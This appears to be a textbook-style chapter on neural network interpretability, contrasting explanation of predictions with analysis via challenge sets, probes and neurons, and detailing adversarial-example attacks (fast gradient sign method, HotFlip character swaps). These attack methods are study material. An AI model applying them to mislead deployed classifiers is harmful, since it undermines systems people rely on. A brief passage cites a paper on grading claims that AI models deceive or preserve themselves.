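# Explaining a model's predictions and analysing a model: adversarial examples, challenge sets, probes and neurons

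## Models, predictions and the questions one can ask about them

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because of how people make these networks. Engineers choose how a network learns, but, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they do not choose what it learns. A trained network is a long list of numbers, and hardly anybody can learn much by reading it.

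Some methods aim to explain a prediction, which means saying, in terms a person can understand, why the model produced that output. Other methods analyse the model to establish what it can do, where it fails or what information it holds, and they need not explain any particular output. Both kinds are called "interpretability" or "explainability", so it is easy to mistake a result of one kind for a result of the other.

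### From input to output

A neural network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. The textbook chapter artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines the simplest type as a chain of functions,

f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))),

where x is the input and each fᵢ is a layer. A layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each number in the new list comes from one unit, or neuron, and a neuron does very little. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into 0. Without some bend of this sort, extra layers would be pointless, since a linear function of a linear function is just another linear function. The weights come from training: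 an algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them, a few examples at a time, in whatever direction reduces the error.

The output of the last layer is the prediction. In a network that classifies film reviews, it might be a score, which a rule then turns into a label (for example, "positive" if the score is above zero). Each earlier layer also computes a list of numbers for the review. This list is called a representation of the input, and the numbers in it are called activations.

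Nobody labels those numbers, whereas older language-processing systems used features that people had designed, such as parts of speech or classes of words, and one could at least look up how much weight the system gave each feature. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) contrast these systems with "end-to-end" networks, which map text straight to a prediction, and in which training determines the steps in between. The textbook chapter's network for recognising handwritten digits, a beginner's exercise, has 784 inputs, one middle layer of 512 neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of about 407,000 weights and biases, while language models have billions.

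### Four questions

Suppose a company uses a network to label film reviews, and somebody there wants to understand it. That could mean at least four things:

- Where does the model fail? One looks for inputs that it gets wrong, perhaps a review whose label flips after a single typo.
- How does it do on a chosen phenomenon? To find out about negation, one collects a few hundred sentences with "not" or "never" in them and counts the correct labels.
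- What does it encode? Now the object of study is a representation. Can one work out from the activations of a middle layer whether the review is in the past tense?
- Why did it give this output? Yesterday the network labelled one particular review negative, and one wants to know what in that review led to the label, and by way of what computation.

Belinkov and Glass treat these under separate headings in their survey, and only the question about *this output* asks for an explanation of a prediction. (Other surveys draw the line in much the same place; Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, separate "what" a model knows from "why" it makes certain predictions.)

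Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the network gets 92% of the negated sentences right, it may be relying on the negation or on some other word that happens to appear in negated sentences, and the accuracy would be the same either way. The questions also require different access to the model. Inputs and outputs are enough to find failures and to measure accuracy on a phenomenon. Barez and colleagues call this behavioural study, in which one collects pairs of an input x and an output f(x) over a finite test set and treats the model as a black box. Finding out what a model encodes requires recording its activations.

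Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one input, or that input and its close neighbours, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. For example, "The model labelled this review negative because of the word *dull*" is local. "The model labels any review containing *dull* as negative" is global, and it takes much more evidence to support.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

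An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers conflate plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility with two absurd examples. A complete copy of the model's weights, offered as an explanation, is perfectly faithful but no use to anyone. In the second example, people are asked which words they would go by in judging a review, and their answer is presented as the explanation of the model's judgement. This explanation is perfectly plausible but has nothing to do with the model.

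The second sort of mistake is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be how the model got there. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be worse than having none. There is some evidence that people are open to this kind of persuasion. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on the explanations that language models give for their own answers, cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was incorrect, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recounts. (A wrong answer can still come with a faithful explanation of how the model arrived at it, so these studies bear on plausibility only.)

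An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights the supposedly important words of each input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights are random. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore counts utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third property alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

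Faithfulness is hard to check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to rate explanations, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Checking explanations against the correct answers doesn't work either, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an explanation that attributes a review's positive label to "the" and "a" rather than to "great". This explanation could be faithful even though it looks wrong. The training data may have contained an accidental pattern in those words that the model really does rely on, in which case the fault lies with the model.

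Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs. They would rather researchers measured how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs, and asked whether that is enough for the purpose. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled, and part of Sun's thesis tests whether the existing metrics for models' written reasoning are reliable.

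### Natural language inference

Several experiments in later sections use natural language inference (NLI). In this task, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to determine whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. There are usually three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows, as "Some men are playing a sport" follows from "A soccer game with multiple males playing". It is contradiction if the hypothesis cannot be true given the premise, and neutral if the hypothesis might or might not be true.

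Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, made the task practical for neural networks by collecting 570,152 such pairs, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Basing both sentences on the same photo mostly removes doubt about whether they describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", for example, contradict each other only if they concern the same boat. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other people each added a label to the original one. All five labels agreed in 58% of these cases, and at least three agreed in 98%.

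Natural language inference (NLI) is a good task for detecting when models are right for the wrong reason. Lyu and colleagues mention that a model can do decently on NLI datasets from the hypothesis alone, which should not be possible if getting the label right required comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

NLI was a standard test of language understanding for some years, then largely fell out of use. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that, of the major large language model releases up to then, only GPT-3's had reported an NLI score. They tested six open models on five NLI benchmarks. The best model scored 80 to 90% on some of them, but none exceeded 70% on a set built specifically to defeat models. They also examined 40 of the strongest model's "errors" on one popular benchmark and found some ambiguity over the right label in every case. NLI matters here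 mostly because so much of the research on explanation and analysis developed around it.

### A toy classifier with a known logic

With a real network, nobody has the true account of a prediction to hold an explanation up against. One way round this is to work with a model whose logic is known in advance. Here is a very small one, which labels reviews as positive or negative. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: g is 1 if the review contains the word "good", n is 1 if it contains "not", and l is 1 if it contains "long". No other word has any effect, and neither does word order. The middle layer has three neurons, and the output is a score s:

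```
h1 = ReLU(g - n)
h2 = ReLU(g + n - 1)
h3 = l
s  = 2*h1 - 2*h2 + 0*h3 - 0.5
```

The label is positive when s is above 0 and negative otherwise.

For the review "good", h1 is 1 and the other two neurons are 0, so s = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the label is positive. For "not good", h1 is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and h2 is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so s = −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 and the label is negative. A review with neither word activates neither h1 nor h2, so s equals the bias, −0.5, and the label is again negative, by a small margin.

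The label is positive exactly when the review contains "good" and does not contain "not". The neuron h1 is active when the review contains "good" without "not", and it raises the score. The neuron h2 is active when the review contains both words, and it lowers the score. A review that contains "not" without "good" activates neither of them, so it gets the default score of −0.5. The neuron h3 indicates whether "long" is present, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it does not affect the score or the label. This is a complete description of the network's logic, and later sections compare each method's results with it.

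We can compare this network with Model B, the same classifier without h2. Model B's score is s = 2·h1 + 0·h3 − 0.5. Each row of the table covers two of the eight possible inputs, one with "long" and one without.

| "good" | "not" | h1 | h2 (toy classifier only) | Toy classifier's score | Model B's score | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | negative |
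| no | yes | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | negative |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | positive |
| yes | yes | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | negative |

The labels are identical on all eight inputs. Only the score for "not good" differs: −2.5 from the toy classifier, −0.5 from Model B.

This small difference is a problem for the Model Assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying many tests of faithfulness (they report it without endorsing it). It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions would then have to be unfaithful. But the toy classifier has a neuron for "good" together with "not", and Model B has none. If "prediction" means the label, the two models always make the same predictions but differ internally. If it means the score, they are different functions,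 so this pair is not a counterexample. The assumption still fails in general, and Lyu and colleagues reject it with the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but compute it in different ways.

The same is true of trained networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then searched each network for the smallest group of neurons that carried the running answer. A group qualified if copying in its activations from another sequence made the output follow that other sequence at least about 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

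Researchers have long studied tiny models to find out how a network really works. Belinkov and Glass recall that Rumelhart and McClelland, who trained a network to form English past tenses in 1986, also studied a version with 8 inputs and 8 outputs because they could describe it exhaustively. More recently, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions. These networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation of a given form, and they found that several incompatible candidates passed the field's tests perfectly.

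The toy classifier is easier to explain than any model a researcher meets in practice, because its weights were chosen to be easy to read. The textbook chapter shows the difference with a network of two hidden neurons for the rule "if x then y, else z". When the weights are picked by hand, we can see the rule in them. A network trained on examples of the same rule is accurate to within 1%, but it has weights like 2.47 and −2.74, which can be quite different in another run, and it is already hard to see why it works. Explaining the toy classifier correctly is therefore only the easiest test available, but a method that fails it has a real problem.

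## How surveys separate explanation from analysis

Surveys differ on which methods explain a model's predictions and which analyse the model. They disagree about adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong), challenge sets (test sets that isolate one phenomenon), probes (small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations) and studies of single neurons. The classification affects what people take a result to prove. If a survey lists adversarial examples under "explanations", a reader may expect one to show why the model answered as it did, but under "analysis" the reader would expect only a failure to investigate.

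### Explaining a model, explaining an outcome, and inspection

The most formal boundary comes from Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. They start from a black box b, which is a function from inputs to labels, and a dataset D. Three different problems then arise for a model that already exists:

```
model explanation:    f(b, D) = c_g    then  e_g(c_g) = E
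outcome explanation:  f(b, D) = c_l    then  e_l(b, c_l, x) = e
inspection:           f(b, D) = v
```

In model explanation, the method f produces a second predictor, c_g, that mimics the black box on all inputs and that people can follow, such as a decision tree. A set of explanations E comes out of that second predictor. Outcome explanation is less ambitious. The predictor c_l only has to be understandable locally, and the result is one explanation e for one input x, such as a single path through a tree. Inspection produces no predictor at all. Its result v is a picture or a text that helps people understand how the black box works, or why it returns some predictions more often than others. (A fourth problem, designing a model that is transparent from the start, doesn't arise for a network that somebody has already trained.)

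For the toy classifier, a model explanation could be the rule "positive if the review contains *good* and does not contain *not*, otherwise negative". An outcome explanation for the review "good long" could be that it meets both conditions. A chart of how the score changes when *not* appears would be inspection.

Guidotti and colleagues measure how well the second predictor mimics the black box by comparing the two models' labels, and they call this measure fidelity. The rule above has perfect fidelity to both the toy classifier and Model B, so fidelity in this sense is weaker than faithfulness. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) also warn, in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, that a stand-in of this kind, called a surrogate model, may reach its predictions by a completely different mechanism from the original model.

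Guidotti and colleagues classify neuron visualisations as inspection, citing as one example a pair of tools that display the activations in each layer while a network processes images or video. Adversarial examples appear earlier in the survey, as a reason to want explanations rather than a method of providing them. If an invisible change to a picture of a tomato makes a network label it a dog, people have reason to doubt the network.

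The boundary around inspection is not very firm, though. Guidotti and colleagues classify integrated gradients, a method that scores each part of an input for its contribution to one prediction, as inspection, but they classify image masks that highlight the pixels behind one prediction as outcome explanation. They even describe one technique as "an inspection for outcome explanation". In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) objects to treating the two as rival categories, because a method can easily both study a finished model from outside and produce a result about one outcome.

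### What a model encodes and why it predicts

Belinkov and Glass instead use analysis as the general term and treat explaining predictions as one theme within it, alongside probes, visualisation, challenge sets and adversarial examples. Their discussion of explaining predictions is one of the shortest. They call the topic relatively under-explored and ask for more work on it.

Belinkov and Glass separate explanation from analysis for practical reasons. One way to get explanations is to train a model to produce them along with its answers, but this requires people to write explanations for the training data, and these are hard to collect. Another way is to pick out the parts of the input that mattered most. Belinkov and Glass accept such methods as explaining predictions, but remark that they reveal little about the computations inside the network.

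They also leave out of that theme some work that later surveys include. They put experiments that erase a word or a hidden unit and measure the change in the output under "other methods", and scores for the importance of input words under visualisation. Lyu and colleagues later made both into families of explanation methods. The same kinds of experiments were now interpreted differently. If erasing a word lowered the probability of "positive", that counted as evidence about why the model had predicted "positive".

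By 2020, explanation and analysis had separate tutorials at the main conferences. In July, Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) presented *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*. They named probing classifiers, behavioural studies with test suites, and interactive visualisation as the main lines of analysis work, and complained that these still lacked a common framework. A tutorial in November covered explanations of individual predictions; its classification of adversarial examples is discussed below.

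Danilevsky and colleagues write for end users who want to know how a model arrived at its result. They cover outcome explanation, as Guidotti and colleagues define it, and leave out explanations of a model's behaviour in general. That scope excludes challenge sets and probes. A probe might show that layer six encodes the past tense, for example, but this would not help a user understand why their loan application failed.

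Of the 50 papers in that survey, 46 give local explanations and 4 give global ones. The survey selected papers that justify predictions, so this split isn't evidence that researchers mostly explain single predictions. Danilevsky and colleagues say the low number of global papers is no surprise given that focus. The count of techniques is more informative. In 29 of the 50 papers, the explanation consists of importance scores for features, usually words.

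Lyu and colleagues separate explanation from analysis by the question each answers. "What" work establishes how far a model encodes some piece of knowledge. "Why" work addresses which factors caused the model's prediction. These can be input features, structures in the model or decision rules. Probes, challenge sets, adversarial attacks, prompting and some visualisation fall under "what".

Lyu and colleagues separate explanation from analysis because a model may encode information without using it. A translation model, for example, might encode the syntactic tree of a source sentence but not use it to translate. This is a good reason not to treat probes as answering the "why" question, but it is less clear that it applies to adversarial attacks. Someone running an attack changes the input and watches the output change, which is already a small causal experiment rather than a measurement of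 stored knowledge. Lyu and colleagues group attacks and challenge sets as "behavioral tests" without arguing separately for where they belong. They also cite one 2019 paper on attacks twice, first as an example of "what" work and a page later to illustrate why explainability is useful (it can reveal that a model is vulnerable to small changes in its input).

Lyu and colleagues place studies of neurons among the five families of explanation methods, in the family that analyses a model's internal structures, and not in the list of "what" methods. Their examples are neurons that activate inside quotation marks or in response to negation. They also name neurons as one of the units in which an explanation can be expressed, along with input features, examples and concepts, but their table of the five families lists no family with neurons as its unit.

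Lyu and colleagues place a neuron for quotation marks under "why", but by the standard they apply to probes, this looks like "what" work, because knowing what the neuron responds to does not tell us whether any particular output depended on it. They also list neuron methods under counterfactual intervention, which fits better because these methods erase or perturb a neuron to see the effect on the prediction. The same neuron can therefore be studied in either way, depending on whether researchers only watch it or also change it.

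### Where the surveys contradict one another

*Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, a November 2020 tutorial by Wallace, Gardner and Singh, grouped adversarial attacks with saliency maps (highlights on the words that most influenced a prediction) as "example-specific interpretations". The outline also included challenge sets and probing, but only as context, as other ways of understanding models. Adversarial attacks are in the main group because they are another way to find out which changes to an input change the prediction and which do not.

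Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) argue more fully for the same classification in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. An adversarial example usually starts from an input that the model gets right. It shows how much that input can change before the prediction becomes wrong, which they say "informs us about the logic involved". It also explains by contrasting two inputs, and they cite work in social science for the claim that people find contrastive explanations easier to understand.

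Madsen and colleagues disagree with Lyu and colleagues about how much an answer to "why" has to contain, though both can agree on all the facts. Suppose that replacing one word with a synonym turns a positive label into a negative one. This is a causal fact about a particular prediction, but it doesn't show what the network did with either word, and two networks could make the same mistake for unrelated reasons. The test that Madsen and colleagues propose for adversarial explanations requires the predicted label to change while the correct label stays the same. Passing it proves that the model has made a real error, but doesn't show how the model came to make it.

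The surveys also disagree about probes. Madsen and colleagues class them as global explanations, which summarise some aspect of a whole model, and say they show what linguistic information the model uses. "Uses" is too strong if a model can encode information without using it. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, treat probing as one of three kinds of local interpretation. Yet they define local methods as those that explain specific decisions to users without expertise in machine learning, and probes don't fit either part of that definition well.

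Perhaps Luo and colleagues count probing as local because they say it examines a model's internal states "when given certain inputs". Søgaard notes that in a related technique, the function that delivers the explanation is global, but its output depends on the input. The same is true of a probe, which researchers train on the activations from many reviews and can then apply to the activations from a single one. Its training is therefore global, though its use can be local. Neither label makes the probe's output a reason for the model's prediction.

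Søgaard calls a method global if and only if it includes a step that fits new parameters by minimising some objective over a sample of data. Probes are global because they are fitted this way. Challenge sets are local because they involve no fitting and don't have to be representative samples, even though their result is typically an accuracy over hundreds of sentences. The definition deliberately ignores whether a method describes single predictions or produces statistics about many of them, so anyone who reads "local" in the usual sense of "about one input" will misunderstand the classification.

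Other interpretability methods also receive contradictory labels. Søgaard compared ten taxonomies of these methods. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of those were classified inconsistently. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. Most taxonomies classify it as local, but one classifies it as both local and global. The sample is small and consists of techniques like LIME rather than challenge sets or probes. Still, if researchers disagree on how to label LIME, which has a precise published procedure, a label alone is weak evidence of what any method establishes.

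The table compares the classifications, including that of Barez and colleagues, whose criteria come next. A dash means the method has no clear place in that scheme.

| Source | Adversarial examples | Challenge sets | Probes | Neuron-level work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | a reason to want explanations | – | – | inspection |
| Belinkov and Glass | analysis | analysis | analysis | analysis (visualisation) |
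| Belinkov and colleagues | – | analysis | analysis | – |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | – | out of scope, as general behaviour | out of scope, as general behaviour | – |
| Wallace and colleagues | explanation of one prediction | other method | other method | – |
| Madsen and colleagues | local explanation | global, if "behavioral probes" count | global explanation | global explanation (rules) |
| Luo and colleagues | – | – | local interpretation | – |
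| Søgaard | – | local method | global method | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | "what" | "what" | "what" | "why" |
| Barez and colleagues | behavioural | behavioural | mechanistic only with intervention | mechanistic only with intervention |

Madsen and colleagues have no category called challenge sets, but their "behavioral probes" need only a model's outputs and an additional dataset, which is very close to what other researchers mean by a challenge set.

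### Looking inside the model and intervening on it

Barez and colleagues set two criteria for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms by which a network turns inputs into outputs. The work must engage with the inside of the model, meaning its representations, components or learned weights. It must also support causal claims, so researchers have to intervene on the model rather than only record correlations.

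Barez and colleagues draw the boundary in a new place, which excludes benchmarks, attacks and also input attribution, the scoring of words or pixels by their influence on a prediction. They exclude attribution scores because these identify which inputs matter but not the computations that link those inputs to the output. In the survey by Danilevsky and colleagues, such scores make up most of what counts as explanation. Lyu and colleagues say in a footnote that asking how a model makes a prediction is essentially the same as asking why. For them, naming the influential words can be a complete answer, while Barez and colleagues treat it as only a first step.

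The two criteria exclude different things. Comparing the labels for "good" and "not good" is an intervention on the input, so a behavioural test can have causal evidence behind it and still fail because it never looks inside. A plain probe has the opposite problem. It works on activations, and all it establishes is that the information is there to find. If researchers then take the direction that a probe has found in the activations and use it to change the model's behaviour, the study becomes mechanistic. What counts, then, is the whole experiment more than the name of the tool. (This may be why Barez and colleagues can describe probes as one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability a few pages after saying that probes alone don't qualify.)

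An analysis can meet both criteria without explaining a prediction. For example, an intervention might show that one part of a network retrieves facts about Paris, which would be a causal finding about the model's internals. But Barez and colleagues warn that such a finding can capture one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same answer. They also insist that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

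Researchers in neighbouring fields now also separate claims by whether causal evidence supports them. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims that AI models deceive people or try to preserve themselves, gives researchers a checklist for grading each main claim as behavioural, functional or causal-mechanistic. They must avoid the language of intent unless they have causal-mechanistic evidence, and must list two to five other explanations for the same behaviour, such as role-play or confusion.

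### Three requirements for an end-to-end explanation

Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from their different criteria. Lyu and colleagues classify work by whether it investigates what a model encodes or why it made a particular prediction. Søgaard classifies methods by scope, as do Madsen and colleagues, but they define scope differently. Barez and colleagues judge an account by its causal evidence and by how much of the path from input to output it describes. Danilevsky and colleagues choose their material to suit an audience. A method can meet one criterion and fail another, as an adversarial example does when it concerns a single prediction but describes only the model's input and output.

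An explanation of the end-to-end prediction logic, meaning the whole chain of computation from an input to the model's output, should meet three requirements:

1. It is about a prediction. It says why the model gave a particular output, or it gives a general rule from which the reasons for particular outputs follow.
2. It spans input to output. It connects what was in the input, through what the model computed, to the result.
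3. It rests on causal evidence. Somebody has changed the supposed causes and observed the effect, or has derived the effect from the model's actual computation.

These requirements combine ideas from several surveys, none of which should be assumed to endorse the list as it stands. The first comes from the "why" question and from outcome explanation, the second from the complaint that input scores leave out the model's computation, and the third from Lyu and colleagues and Barez and colleagues, who both insist on causes.

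The toy classifier shows what each requirement adds. It labels the review "good long" positive, with a score of 1.5. Here are some true statements about that:

- "The classifier labels every review that contains *not* as negative." This is about the model, and since "good long" doesn't contain "not", it gives no reason for the positive label.
- "Without *good*, the label would have been negative." This is about the prediction and it is causal, but it skips everything between the word and the label.
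- "The neurons h1 and h3 were both active, and the label was positive." This looks inside, but it treats the two neurons alike. Setting h1 to 0 lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the label. Setting h3 to 0 changes nothing.

The following account meets all three requirements. The review contains "good" and not "not", so h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. The neuron h1 adds 2 to the score, the bias subtracts 0.5, and the result is above zero. The word "long" activates h3, whose outgoing weight is 0. We can confirm each step by checking the weights or changing the relevant value.

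The list omits scope and audience on purpose. A global account can explain a single prediction if one can apply it to that case. For example, the rule for the toy classifier's scores covers all eight inputs. An explanation also has to be understandable to somebody, but who that is varies and doesn't change what the model did. Lyu and colleagues mention developers who want to debug a model, researchers who want to improve it, companies that have to comply with regulations, and users deciding whether to rely on an answer. Guidotti and colleagues add the time people have available, since somebody responding to a disaster needs a simpler explanation than somebody reviewing a loan.

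One could object that the second requirement is too strict. Madsen and colleagues cite the social scientist Miller, who holds that a good explanation selects one or two causes from a possibly endless number. By that standard, "because it contains *good*" may be a better explanation for most people than a description of the neurons. This is a fair point about communication, and the requirement partly accommodates it, since a chain from input to output can leave out minor contributions. But the chain can't leave out the model. An account that stops at the influential words may be true, useful and sufficient for its audience, but it is a partial explanation, because it lacks the part that would distinguish the toy classifier from Model B.

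The requirements also set no minimum for usefulness. Guidotti and colleagues point out that nobody needs an explanation if nothing important depends on whether a picture contains a cat. A challenge set that reveals a dangerous weakness is more useful than a complete explanation of one trivial prediction.

### Terminology and law

"Explainability" and "interpretability" don't mark any of these boundaries, because researchers don't agree on how the two words differ. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable but that interpretable models do not always yield valid explanations. A third group, which includes Lyu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, uses the words interchangeably. Luo and colleagues say the choice depends partly on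 the research community, with machine learning researchers tending to write "interpretability" and human–computer interaction researchers tending to write "explainability".

European law requires explanations of decisions and tests of models in separate provisions. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gave people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, though legal scholars still disputed its extent when Guidotti and colleagues wrote. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on this right in case C-203/22, in which a woman in Austria was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held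 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, so an account that would fail the second requirement above can still meet the legal standard. Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models themselves, including by adversarial testing. The Act as adopted had Article 86 apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing much of the regime for high-risk systems, so that date may have changed. Zhong notes that the kind of explanation the GDPR and the AI Act require depends on the context.

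## Adversarial examples: what breaks a prediction

Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong, and they can differ from the original by a single letter. In an example from *HotFlip* (2017), by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, a classifier labelled a news item about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto as "World" with 57% confidence. Changing one letter, from "mood" to "mooP", made the classifier label it "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence.

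The new letter caused the model to change its label, but it is an odd reason for the new label. The surveys disagree on roughly this point. Madsen and colleagues treat such examples as explanations of single predictions, as do Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022) in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, but Lyu and colleagues don't. How much an adversarial example explains depends on how people search for one and what they find.

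### The search

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write the search in two ways. Let x₀ be the original input, which the model f puts in class c, and let c' be some other class:

```
smallest change:   minimise d(x, x₀)   subject to  f(x) = c'
strongest effect:  maximise f_c'(x)    subject to  d(x, x₀) ≤ δ
```

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, f_c'(x) is the probability that the model assigns to class c', and δ limits how far the input may move. An attacker who will accept any wrong label replaces the condition f(x) = c' with f(x) ≠ c.

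Neither formula includes the correct label. An adversarial example has to be a mistake, so a person must still put the altered input in class c, and the formulas assume that a small enough distance ensures this. The assumption holds fairly well for pictures, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat if no pixel changes by more than a hundredth of its range. It works badly for text, where adding "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the correct label. People who attack text classifiers therefore have to impose separate conditions on meaning.

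### One step along the gradient

Nobody can try every small change to a picture with hundreds of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, θ is the weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel changes by the same small amount ε, brighter where that raises the loss and darker where brightening would lower it. The altered picture is x + η, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

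With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, the method raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. People can still read digits altered by this much. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network on altered digits as well as clean ones, its error rate on attacks fell to 17.9%, but training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or higher.

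Goodfellow and colleagues also had a theory of why such a small step has such a large effect. If a neuron computes a weighted sum w·x, a change of η in the input changes the sum by w·η. Choosing η = ε·sign(w) gives every term the same sign, so the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and an average weight of 0.1, moving every pixel by 0.01 shifts the sum by 0.78, while moving one pixel would typically shift it by 0.001. Networks consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly, so the same accumulation should happen in them. They took the success of their fast linear method as evidence for this theory.

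The success of the gradient-sign attack doesn't settle whether linearity explains adversarial examples, because the attack works even where the network isn't linear. A ReLU network is linear only within regions of its input space, and crossing from one region into another means that some neuron has switched on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured these regions directly and found that an ordinary image and its adversarial version lay in different ones. The gradient-sign direction also tended to cross more regions than a random direction did.

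A perturbation can be hard to interpret even when the linear account is exactly right. Logistic regression is a linear model, so the fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging change possible within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was just the pattern of signs of the model's weights, but the researchers remark that a person wouldn't readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

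### Swapping letters and words

Text has no brightness to adjust, and nobody can move "good" by 0.01 in the direction of "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues found a way to use the gradient anyway. Each character enters their network as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Swapping character a for character b moves the 1 from one position to another, and the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the effect:

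estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

HotFlip needs only one forward and one backward pass to score every possible swap at every position in the text. To combine several swaps, it uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and recomputes the gradient for each.

The main target was a classifier that read news items character by character and sorted them into four subjects. The attack succeeded on 98% of the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues then used crowd workers to test whether the altered items kept their meaning. The workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on clean items to 85.7% on altered ones.

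Attacking a classifier that reads whole words was much harder, because replacing a word usually changes the meaning. The attack could replace a word with another only if the two had similar representations (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech, and it left common function words alone. Under these rules, one or two replacements produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had got right. This version of the method therefore cannot explain the predictions for the other 98%.

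Some of the 41 are suggestive, though. One very negative review called "Enigma" a good name for such an unapproachable film, and replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped the label. The classifier may be counting praise regardless of what the praise is for, but other mechanisms would produce the same flip.

For the character-level network, Ebrahimi and colleagues also examined the representations of the altered words. After they changed "local" to "loral", the words with the nearest representations were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals". So a typo can move a word's representation towards that of an unrelated word, which at least partly explains how the edit leads to the wrong label. They learned this by inspecting the activations, since the adversarial example only identified which words to inspect.

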